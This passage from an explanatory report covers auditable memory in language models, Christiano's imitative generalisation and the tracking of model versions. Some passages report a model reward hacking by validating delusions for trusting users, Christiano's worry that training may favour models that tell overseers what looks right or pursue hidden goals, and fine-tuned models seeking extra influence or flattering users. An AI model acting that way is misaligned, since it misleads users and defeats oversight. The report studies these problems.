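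Ordinary retrieval is a fairer baseline. Feldman and colleagues gave a standard model of the same size four Wikipedia passages with each question. The model with retrieval beat the web-trained Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5% to 36.9%) and T-REx (86.4% to 54.5%), but lost on PopQA (33.9% to 50.6%) and SimpleQA Verified (15.3% to 21.7%). These results give no clear reason to prefer a limited memory model for accuracy alone, and the stronger reason to use one is control over the facts the model draws on.

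### Deleting facts

The standard test of deletion uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The developer trains a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget ten of the authors. The deletion succeeds if a statistical test can't distinguish the model's answers about those ten from the answers of a model that never learned about them (p > 0.05).

Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries. Their model passed with a p-value of 0.31 and kept its score for general usefulness. Negative preference optimisation, the best method that changes the weights, also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but it damaged related knowledge, which lowered the usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.45. Other weight-based methods either failed to forget or ruined the model. Co-LMLM also passed by deleting entries.

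These results are good, but the conditions were easy. The authors are fictional, so nothing about them could have entered the weights during pretraining, and the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. Also, a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test did not detect a difference.

### Following one correction

Correcting a real fact takes more work. Suppose a database lists the composer Maria Holt's birth year as 1931, and an archivist discovers that it was 1913.

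The operator first has to find every entry with the wrong year. The relational version could contain several, because the annotating model made up relation names as it went along. The 54.6 million triplets use 8.5 million different relation names. If the operator corrects "Birth Date" and misses "Year of Birth", some queries will still return 1931.

Co-LMLM stores every mention of a fact in the corpus as a separate entry, so correcting a birth year that appears in 40 articles takes 40 edits. The annotation rules also favour the shortest text that answers the question, so an entry may contain only "1931", and the operator has to follow its link to the source document to find out whose birth year it is. The operator can then easily replace the value without changing its key, because the model computed the key from the words before the date. But the keys of later facts in the same article may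 still carry traces of "1931", because the model computed them from text that included the old date.

A useful record of the change would include the old and new values, the evidence for the correction, the date, and the identifiers of all the edited entries. lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, the download page for the web-trained version, offers weights for use with a separately released index, so the record would also need version numbers for both. It would also need to state how similar a stored key must be to count as a match, because the operator can change the answers by changing that threshold.

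Next, the operator should ask for Holt's birth year in several wordings and read the lookups as well as the answers, because a model can retrieve one thing and write another. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, a model from Zhao and colleagues looked up the manager who had made him a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". The name must have come from the weights, and an operator who read only the biography would miss the mismatch. Co-LMLM seems to make this mistake rarely. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers to PopQA questions and found that 32 came from retrieving the wrong text and 12 from never looking up the relevant fact. In the remaining one, the model retrieved the right answer but didn't give it.

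The hardest part is finding conclusions that depend on the old year. If Holt died in 1990, a model that looks up both dates and subtracts will now calculate that she lived to about 77. But if an article gave her age at death as 59, the database probably contains "59" as a separate entry, which the correction doesn't change.

Zhao and colleagues tested edits of this kind with questions that require a chain of lookups, such as finding a person's country and then its capital. After changes to the underlying facts, their model answered 69.6% of 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for the best competing method. The conditions were favourable, because the database was the benchmark's own complete set of facts. Neither of the competing methods edits weights, so the result doesn't show whether databases handle the consequences of a change better than edited weights do. Feldman and colleagues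 tested only deletion, not changed values.

Even so, database edits are easier to review. Changing a fact in the weights alters many numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers which fact changed or what else did. With a database, a reviewer can compare the old text with the new and undo a mistake exactly.

Deleting a single fact is riskier than correcting it, because the model may not report that the fact is missing. Co-LMLM uses the closest remaining entry if its similarity is at least 0.7, and that entry could be another composer's birth year. Otherwise it generates text from its weights. The relational version usually inserts "unknown" when it finds no good match, but Zhao and colleagues had not trained it to handle that response.

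### The assumptions that stay in the weights

These databases deliberately leave out general expectations, such as a model's prior about lifespans. Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark facts in 60,000 documents, then trained smaller models to imitate it. They told Gemini to skip whatever an educated adult would know, whatever follows from common sense, and whatever someone's job implies. "Paris is the capital of France" therefore stays in the weights, and so does the expectation that firefighters put out fires. Limited memory models make specific facts explicit but keep most background assumptions hidden, unlike systems whose predictions depend on assumptions that people can read.

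Those assumptions still affect answers about specific facts. Without lookups, Co-LMLM completed 27.4% of the T-REx statements correctly. One statement describes a man born in 1968 as "an Indian" and leaves the next word blank. The answer is "actor", which a model could guess without having stored any facts about him.

The weights also determine when the model looks something up. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, scores rose by up to 9.3 percentage points, so the model had often failed to consult a database that could have helped. But forced lookups also caused errors on PopQA, where they corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong.

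When several entries could answer a question, Co-LMLM takes the one with the most similar key, whether or not its source is reliable. Asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, and the choice among them works like a prior over which book the user means. Both names are readable, but the reason for preferring one is encoded in vectors that are hard to interpret.

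The relational version's queries are easier to audit, since anyone can read "Napoleon, Birth Date" and see what the model was looking up. Feldman and colleagues tested a compromise that writes each query as a plain English question. In their comparison, it was much less accurate than Co-LMLM, scoring 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified against 21.7%, and it took 13 times as long to form a query.

Co-LMLM's keys also tie the database to one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so its queries may no longer match the old keys even though the stored text is the same. An operator could recompute the keys by running the new model over the corpus, but the same question might then retrieve a different entry. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the index after fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

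In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to move more than facts into readable storage. Their model has a memory of one million entries, each 16 tokens long, that it can use at every layer. A fifth of the entries hold facts that people selected, and these stay fixed. Training fills the rest with whatever helps the model predict text, which the designers expect to include grammar and associations between ideas. In principle, this could expose some of the assumptions that the other two systems leave in the weights. But software can turn any 16 tokens into text, even if the result is meaningless, and Yu and colleagues don't show that a reader can understand the learned entries.

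They report large gains on one task, completing facts, where their model scored 80.9% and a standard model scored 56.8% after 100,000 training examples. The questions came from the fixed facts, which they had excluded from the training data, so the gap is probably due in large part to their model having access to information that the standard model lacked. The memory also doesn't account for all the correct answers. For 29% of the model's correct answers to questions about how two things are related, no layer had retrieved a relevant entry.

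### Whether it would work at scale

No one has published results for a limited memory model anywhere near the size of a leading commercial system. The evidence suggests that the benefit for rare facts might persist at that scale. SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model, has almost five times as many parameters as the largest Co-LMLM and was trained on over 100 times as much text. It scored higher than Co-LMLM on general trivia (45.1% to 36.9%) but much lower on obscure subjects (24.0% to 50.6%). More training seems to have helped mostly with facts that many documents repeat.

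Keeping those common facts out of the weights could be harder in a large model. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, Co-LMLM's annotators missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If they miss mentions at random, a fact that appears 10,000 times in the corpus still counts towards the prediction loss about 260 times. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn a fact poorly if they see it fewer than a few hundred times, so the most repeated facts could still end up in the weights. A large model might also infer a deleted fact from others that remain, such as Holt's birth year from her age at death.

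Computing overhead is a smaller obstacle. The relational version needed 72% more computation for training and took 2.2 times as long to write each token, but Co-LMLM avoids much of this because it does not write out its queries. The larger uncertainty is the effect of fine-tuning. Commercial models are fine-tuned extensively after pretraining, and if the fine-tuning text states facts without marking them, it could teach the model to answer from memory again. Zhao and colleagues expect that marking facts in that text too would prevent this, but they have not tested it at scale.

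## Making predictions depend on assumptions people can read

A database can hold facts such as Napoleon's date of birth, but the general expectations a model applies to every question stay in its weights. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed making those expectations readable too. A computer would search for a text of background assumptions, and people would judge how plausible the text was. Each prediction would then match what a person would predict if they took the text as true. Christiano called this "learning the prior". It is also called imitative generalisation, after a simplified version in Barnes (2021), *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

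### A prior that nobody chose

The usual approach to forecasting trains a network on D, a set of past questions with known answers, and applies it to D*, a set of questions about the coming years. Many functions fit D, and training might find the one with the smallest weights, or the one that the optimiser reaches most easily. Christiano objected that none of these tendencies comes close to what a thoughtful person would conclude from D. This matters little on questions like those in D, because the known answers correct the network's mistakes, but D* has no known answers.

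Barnes gives an example in which every husky in the labelled photos happens to be standing on snow, while some huskies in the new photos are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labelled photos perfectly, and so does "a photo with many white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky". A network may well learn the second rule, which a person would reject at once, even without knowing what a husky is.

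Christiano regarded this as a safety problem as well as a waste of data, for two reasons. First, if developers train a model to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, an honest model would do well, but so would one that predicts which answer will look best to its overseers. The two differ only on questions that people can't check, and the second may be simpler, in which case training could favour it. Second, if the prior is crude, training might find a network that contains a capable reasoner with a better prior and its own goals, which predicts well only as long as that serves those goals. Both arguments are theoretical, and Christiano thought it unclear how much either would matter in practice.

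### Searching for a text

The proposal replaces the network's prior with a person's. Let Z be a text of background assumptions, such as a few rules for extending trends and estimates of some important quantities. The search looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over the questions x and answers y in D. Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to the text before seeing the data. f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person would give to answer y on question x if everything in Z were true. This is the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so by Bayes' rule the winning Z is the text that the person would find most probable after studying all of D. Nobody has to study all of D, though, because each judgment concerns either the text or a single question.

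There could be billions of such judgments, so networks learn to imitate them. In Barnes's version, the procedure has four steps.

1. People rate how plausible various texts are, and how plausible various answers are if a given text is true. One network learns to predict each kind of rating.
2. A search uses the two networks to find the text with the highest score, Z*.
3. As the search moves into new kinds of text, people rate those as well, and the networks train again.
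4. People read Z* and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A third network learns to imitate these answers, then answers the rest of D*.

In the dog example, Z* would be a guide to breeds. A person who had read it could recognise a husky on grass, and the third network would learn from that person's labels. Because the person would handle the change from snow to grass, the network would need to generalise only from some photos in D* to others in the same set.

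A reader asked Barnes how imitative generalisation differed from training a predictor to explain itself and penalising explanations that sounded suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing ties such an explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. A model could classify images by their white pixels but mention fluffy coats in its explanation. In imitative generalisation, a text is scored only on the predictions people make using it, so a guide that left out the useful information would score badly. The assumptions in the file are therefore the ones behind the predictions, which is not true of most written priors, including those that GPT-3.5-turbo stated but did not follow.

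Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty too. For an epidemic, it might state that each case leads to between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. Z is then a distribution over hypotheses, and the search maximises

average log-likelihood − KL(Z, prior)

The reward-training objective that Korbak and colleagues analysed has the same form, with β = 1 and the log-likelihood as the reward. Its best solution is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the posterior. Barnes notes that the search would then reproduce a correct Bayesian update on the whole of D.

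### How much the human prior can do

People might give text A a prior of 0.1 and text B, which looks far-fetched, a prior of 0.001. Readers who accept A give each correct label a probability of 0.8, while readers who accept B give it 0.9. A starts ahead by 100 to 1, but each labelled example multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The texts are almost level after 39 examples, B takes the lead at the 40th, and after 100 it leads by about 1,300 to 1.

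This is how Bayes' rule should work, since people's first impressions are sometimes wrong, but it limits what human judgment can prevent. A text with a prior of 10^−1000 would overtake A after about 19,500 examples if it had the same advantage as B, and training sets can contain billions of examples. The human prior has a lasting effect only when texts fit the data about equally well, as with Barnes's two husky rules, which the labelled photos can't distinguish.

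The prior also has to stop the search from choosing a text that just lists the answers. For 100 photos of ten breeds, a text could give the label of every photo. Its readers would get every label right, so its score would depend entirely on its prior. Before seeing the labels, a well-calibrated person would give each one a probability of a tenth, and the whole list 10^−100. Text A scores far higher, at 0.1 × 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−11. But few people have any intuition for a probability as small as 10^−100. If a reader gave the list a prior of one in a billion, it would score about 50 times higher than text A, and the search would return the list, which is useless for new photos.

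Barnes would have people pick the more plausible of two texts instead of asking them for such numbers. That is easier, but if a reader picks text A over the list every time, we learn only that the gap is large, since a thousandfold gap would produce the same choices as the real one. To measure the gap, someone would have to break the comparison into smaller steps, for example by asking how much less plausible a list of 58 labels is than a list of 57. This is much harder to do for ordinary prose, because its statements depend on each other.

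### Statements that overlap

Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* examines the difficulty of assigning a joint probability to statements that overlap in meaning. Suppose four statements each describe a husky as a big, fluffy dog much like a wolf, in slightly different words, and each has a probability of 0.9. Because they make nearly the same claim, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the unrelated statement "tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.81. Multiplying all five probabilities would instead give 0.59. With a thousand paraphrases instead of four, multiplying would give a probability close to zero, when the correct figure would still be about 0.81.

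If Z is large, there is probably no clean way to sort its statements into groups that each make one claim and then multiply across groups. A large Z would probably have to be a network that produces statements on request, and such a network can generate a series of sentences whose topic changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences are nearly equivalent but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide the series.

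Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested settling the matter by debate between two AI systems. One might argue that a text has a probability of 10^−30, which is 10^−13 for the first half times 10^−17 for the second half given the first. The other might reply that the second factor is really 10^−11, which makes the total 10^−24. They then split the disputed half and keep splitting until they disagree about only one sentence, which a person can judge.

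Irving was not convinced, because the person must judge that last sentence given everything else in the text. The debate works if a few relations between statements determine the probability of the whole, which they generally don't. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a text makes three claims: the first coin landed heads, the second coin landed heads, and the coins match. Each claim has a probability of one half, any two are both true with probability one quarter, and all three are true with probability one quarter. Changing the last claim to "the coins differ" leaves the probabilities of single claims and pairs the same, but the three claims can no longer all be true. A judge who looked at only two claims at a time couldn't tell that the first text is consistent and the second is impossible.

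Irving thought that an approximate rule might still be good enough if its errors stayed within a known margin, just as computer arithmetic is reliable although it rounds every number. Nobody has worked out the margin. Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes, proposed letting each debater cite what its opponent would have answered in a different debate. This could expose contradictions between debates. For example, a model might support an economic stimulus on the assumption that supply responds strongly to demand, and a higher minimum wage on the assumption that it doesn't, and the contradiction might never come up within either debate. Hubinger conceded that the proposal would miss an inconsistency spread over too many answers to show to a person.

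### Knowledge that does not fit in a text

A few pages of assumptions cannot match what a model stores in billions of weights. Christiano originally proposed letting Z grow into something like a library, which nobody would read in full. Two AI systems would debate what the answer to a question should be if the library were true, quoting the relevant passages, and a person would judge the debate. Another network could generate each page when the debaters asked for it.

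Length is one difficulty. Barnes also doubts that language can convey some kinds of knowledge with reasonable efficiency. Vision is hard to explain in words, though people have good eyes and can use pictures. It is much less clear how anyone would write instructions that let a person predict how a protein folds.

Barnes's alternative makes Z a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "neuron 327 detects dogs' ears". A blind person could then sort photos by running the network and reading which labelled parts were active, without instructions about individual pixels. People would use the human prior to catch false labels. If a part labelled "husky detector" responded to the snow detector but not to ears, tail or coat, a reader could reject the label as implausible even though the network's answers were right. This version relies on the interpretability researchers described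 earlier to check such labels, so it can only be as good as their methods, and their labels are still rough.

About a year after the original proposal, Christiano had moved in the same direction. He told a reader that a Z able to compete with an ordinary network would probably have to look much like that network's weights, and that finding a form of Z people could reason with seemed very hard. He wondered whether the proposal merely restated the original problem. He had also become less hopeful about having one network write out what another had learned. Irving also thinks Z will probably end up being the weights.

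Even a Z that people can apply may not tell them what they want to know. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that Christiano and two colleagues published in 2021, imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave the picture intact. The report argues that even if imitative generalisation works and finds the best possible set of changes to a person's model of the world, the resulting model might not include "diamond" or "robber". It might describe everything in terms of atoms, or of things that match no human concept. A person could follow its rules and predict the video perfectly without learning whether the diamond was still there.

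The same report includes the hopeful reply that people given such a model might quickly see which parts corresponded to familiar things, much as someone with the source code of a simulated world could watch it run and work out which lines moved the people. The correct match might be obvious once someone found it. But the report's standard is a procedure that works whatever the model looks like, and the reply doesn't meet that standard because people could still be left with an accurate predictor they don't understand. An auditor could therefore have a prior that was fully written out and tested line by line, and still be unable to read the assumption they cared about.

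### Cost, and the networks that help

Training a network is efficient because calculus shows which small change to each weight will reduce the error, but there is no such guide for changing a word in a paragraph. The network f's task is also harder than an ordinary predictor's, since it must work out what follows from whichever text the search is considering. Christiano suggested that f need only be accurate for texts close to the current one. He also suggested that people could propose and revise texts while a network learned to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search to texts that a person might write. If the method still required far more computation than ordinary training or predicted worse, developers would have little reason to use it.

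The scheme was also meant to avoid trusting networks outside the conditions they were trained in, yet it relies on networks at every step. A reader objected that if the helpers that make Z usable are trained on D and then used on D*, the same problem arises in the helpers. Christiano replied that developers can train separate helpers on D and D*, or train the same helpers on both, so that no network relies only on its training on D.

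That leaves failures too rare to show up in training. A network trained on N answers could behave perfectly except for one disastrous answer in every 10N questions. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a visible mistake, and a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer over the next 10N questions. Christiano accepted that sampling from D* guarantees good answers only on average, and that developers would need other methods to find rare failures. He claimed that they could at least recognise a bad answer when they found one.

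### Prompts as learned assumptions

The closest test of imitative generalisation so far is *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026). Biddulph and Carroll improved a model's performance by rewriting its instructions and leaving its weights unchanged, so whatever the process learned had to appear in text. A reader of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a 2026 post about an early version of the paper, noted its similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no experiments on the idea itself.

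They used an existing method called GEPA to revise the instructions. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B attempts a batch of tasks under the current instructions. A stronger model reads the attempts and their scores and writes new instructions. If Qwen3-30B-A3B scores better with these on the same batch, they join a pool from which GEPA picks the next instructions to revise.

Biddulph and Carroll built flaws into the scoring of three tasks to see whether the text would reveal that the model had learned to exploit them. In one task, users asked about a delusion, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. The scoring rewarded agreement if earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically, and sensible answers otherwise. One set of optimised instructions had the model classify users as "Skeptic" or "Believer" by whether they checked advice, then debunk the suspicion for Skeptics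 and validate it for Believers. Models trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, also exploited the flaws but mentioned this less consistently in their written reasoning.

When another model edited the text to remove the passages about exploiting the scoring, exploitation became less common and performance on the intended task improved. In rare cases, the remaining passages still indirectly encouraged exploitation.

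Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to finish, but in two of the three tasks no set of instructions fully matched its score. This fits the worry that some of what a network learns is hard to put into words.

Unlike in Christiano's scheme, a model rather than a person applied the text, and no term in the score rewarded plausibility. The instructions were readable because a language model wrote them, and its writing habits took the place of Prior(Z). Those habits also affected what the search found, since the models seemed reluctant to propose exploiting the scoring until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for it.

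The text also leaves out anything the model already did without being told. In an earlier version of a word puzzle, the model was supposed to criticise its own solution, but the scoring rewarded it for not doing so. The model rarely criticised itself under any instructions, so the optimised text didn't have to tell it to hold back. An auditor who read only the instructions would have missed an assumption that was already in the weights.

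### Assumptions written as programs

Two readers can draw different conclusions from the same paragraph. A probabilistic program removes that freedom. It is a piece of code that states how the data could have arisen, with a probability for each uncertain step, and standard software works out what the data imply. The earlier example of the infection test takes three lines:

- There is an outbreak with probability 50%.
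- Each patient is infected with probability 50% in an outbreak and 1% otherwise.
- Each test is positive with probability 90% for infected patients and 10% for others.

Anyone can read these assumptions, change a number and run the program again. In the regression priors described earlier, a language model only fills in the numbers of a fixed equation. Since at least 2023, researchers have also had language models write the whole program from a description in English. People can then inspect the program's inference, but the possibilities it includes still come from an opaque network.

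That choice can matter more than any number in the file. If 20 patients in a row test positive, the program above gives an outbreak a probability close to 1. Suppose a fourth line gave a probability of one in 1,000 that the batch of tests is contaminated and always comes out positive. The odds would then be about 2,100 to 1 in favour of contamination, because contamination would always produce 20 positives in a row, while an outbreak would do so about once in a million times. Without the fourth line, contamination has a prior of zero, which no amount of data can raise, and a reviewer who checks every line of the program may not notice the omission.

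### Models of the world as safeguards

Several researchers want to use formal models to check what an opaque system proposes to do. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that this is the only way to make neural networks reliable. He compares them to a calculator that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the calculator passes 120 tests, he argues, we know only that it is right in those 120 cases, because there is no simple theory of the table that would let us predict the others.

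That claim is too strong. If the 120 tests were a random sample of the sums users will enter, and the calculator passed them all, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 2.5% of those sums. The last step of imitative generalisation relies on this kind of reasoning. Worden is right that the guarantee no longer holds when the questions change, and that it never rules out a rare disaster.

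Worden discusses Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed as an alternative to AI systems that act on their own. He describes a world model that forms hypotheses and estimates their probabilities from evidence, and an inference machine that responds to questions with several possible answers and a probability for each. Scientist AI could then act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's plan would cause harm.

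Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a plan's chances of causing harm under them are 0.1%, 1% and 60%. The overall chance of harm is 0.78%, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the plan, but it would block the plan if the last theory had a probability of 2%. If the system failed to generate that theory, its risk estimate would be about 0.18%. The theories and their probabilities can be explicit, but if a neural network proposes them, its hidden prior still affects which plans the guardrail allows.

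In 2023, Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov proposed the Gaia Network, in which many participants would maintain causal models of the things they know about and share their conclusions for others to build on or dispute. Their published work was mainly a design. Such a network could help auditors because one model might include a hypothesis that another lacks, provided the participants don't all get their models from the same few language models.

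Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to prove that an AI system's plans are safe. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the setting and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI system proposes a plan along with a proof that the plan meets the specification in that model, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the network that found the plan, so it can stay opaque. In 2025 the programme shifted from training specialised AI for this process towards more general tools for writing and checking such models.

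A proof of this kind covers only what the model includes. Worden points out that many harms from AI come about through people, so a safeguard would need to model what people believe and how they will react, as well as physics. Assumptions about people have the least agreed theory behind them, and a developer would be most tempted to ask a language model for them.

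## Identifying and comparing versions

Every measurement of a prior described so far applies to one model at one time. Providers replace their models every few months, so anyone who relies on one of these measurements needs to know which model and conditions it covers, and whether the next version behaves the same way.

### What has to stay fixed

Rebuilding a model's weights requires the training data, training code and random seed, but the saved weights are enough to identify a finished model. A model's answers also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues' model mentioned wolves far less often without its system prompt, and GPT-4.1's expectations in the trust game changed with the prompt's wording.

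Whether a model reasons before replying is easy to leave out of a record, but it can matter even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers. Kaplan asked the model whether it would accept more resources or influence than its task needed. When 75% of the training answers were harmful and the model reasoned before replying, it declined about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With the same weights but reasoning switched off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. Its activations had shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, so the training had changed the model even when its reasoned answers looked normal.

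A usable record of a measured prior therefore includes:

- the weights, plus the data, code and seed if anyone is to rebuild them
- any compression of the weights
- the system prompt
- the sampling settings, including whether the model reasons first
- the serving software and hardware, as far as the auditor knows them
- the exact questions and the unedited answers

The hardware is on the list because Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers.

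### What a hash of the weights proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file that matches is meant to be infeasible. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone who receives a copy can recompute the hash and confirm that the copy is identical.

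A hash does not show how similar two files are. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a decision model moved its weights by a distance of 6.34, less than half a percent of their length of 1,427. Yet in the output layer and three internal layers that the paper lists, only 2 to 7% of the stored numbers stayed unchanged. The new file's hash would be as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash. Saving the same numbers in a different file format also changes the hash, but not the model's answers.

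A matching hash guarantees that a measurement on one copy of a model applies to another copy under the same conditions, but it doesn't describe the model's priors. Kaplan's model has the same hash whether its reasoning is on or off, so an auditor would also need the settings to know which behaviour to expect.

Customers of a commercial service receive text, not the weights, so they cannot compute the hash of the model that answered them. They have to trust the provider or test the answers.

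### Compressed copies

Providers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed copy usually scores almost the same on benchmarks, and developers may describe it as equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The share of questions that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the difference in their accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

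Equivalence needs a stated margin. If d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and m is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy, a standard test needs about

n = 6.18 · d / m²

questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are within the margin. Singh compared two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but d was 17.7%. With a margin of two points, the formula gives about 2,730 problems, so the test was too small to support a claim of equivalence. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance.

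The problem is probably worse for priors, because a prior matters most when there is little evidence, and benchmarks mostly consist of questions with a clear right answer.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, the models were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal.

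The test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither snapshot had checked for divisors, even when it listed possible ones. GPT-4's default answer had changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

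Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, when it called about 99% of the numbers composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. The March score is higher than their result would suggest, probably because the new composites included many even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version recognised as composite.

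This was in effect a change of prior, and arguably an improvement. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that doesn't do the arithmetic should answer "composite". The June version's habit of giving that answer would have been right about 89% of the time on numbers drawn at random from that range.

The change could still break a product built on GPT-4. The June snapshot had largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply to these questions fell from 638 characters to 4. Outsiders could work this out because OpenAI kept both snapshots available under separate names.

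### Names and retirement dates in 2026

A model's name identifies a version only if the provider never changes what it points to. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each Claude model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that any update will get a new ID. Since the 4.6 generation, these IDs have had no date. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, so users can't tell from the form of a name whether it is fixed. OpenAI also offers both fixed and changing names. The name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one snapshot, while chat-latest follows the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026.

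Measurements made through an alias are hard to interpret. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with simulated conversations in October 2025 and compared the results with another group's August results for the same API name. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushback. In October, the helpful behaviours were more common, by a similar factor. Different testers ran the two rounds, which could explain some of the difference, but results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed.

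A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that changes to its request routing, safety classifiers and sampling software can slightly alter behaviour while the weights stay the same. The effect can be larger. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes three incidents that year in which Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt.

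Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, promises at least 60 days. Anthropic has retired both Claude models that Cui and Yu tested with coin flips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026. GPT-4.1, whose prior about trust Yan and colleagues recovered, shuts down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models public again, but acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. Researchers can keep testing an open model as long as someone has a copy of the file.

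Users increasingly have to keep the rest of the record themselves. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts and told developers to move them into their own code. Anthropic's October 2026 API version no longer accepts a temperature setting, which affects methods, such as iterated learning, that depend on how a model samples its answers.

### Comparing answers

An auditor can compare two versions directly by asking both the same questions many times. For example, the auditor could write a passage in which either of two people might have forgotten a password, then ask each version 100 times which one did.

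| Answer | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | 50 | 40 |
| The older person | 30 | 35 |
| The younger person | 20 | 25 |

One measure of distance is half the sum of the differences in the shares:

½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. But two batches of 100 answers from one unchanged model would also differ, by about 0.08 on average. To allow for this, the auditor can pool the 200 answers, shuffle them, split them into two new groups of 100 and recompute the distance, and repeat this thousands of times. About 30% of the shuffles give a distance of 0.10 or more, so the table is very weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 answers per version in the same proportions, the distance expected from chance would fall to about 0.025, and 0.10 would be strong evidence of a change.

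Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting them doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their distance is

average match within old + average match within new − 2 × average match between old and new

For one-word answers, this is the sum of the squared differences in the shares, or 0.015 in the example. When the test was applied to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave different distributions from the weights Meta had released.

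Token probabilities allow much cheaper monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages and used the same kind of shuffling test. In trials on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Suspected changes ranged from 0.8 per service per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through a large gateway returned log-probabilities.

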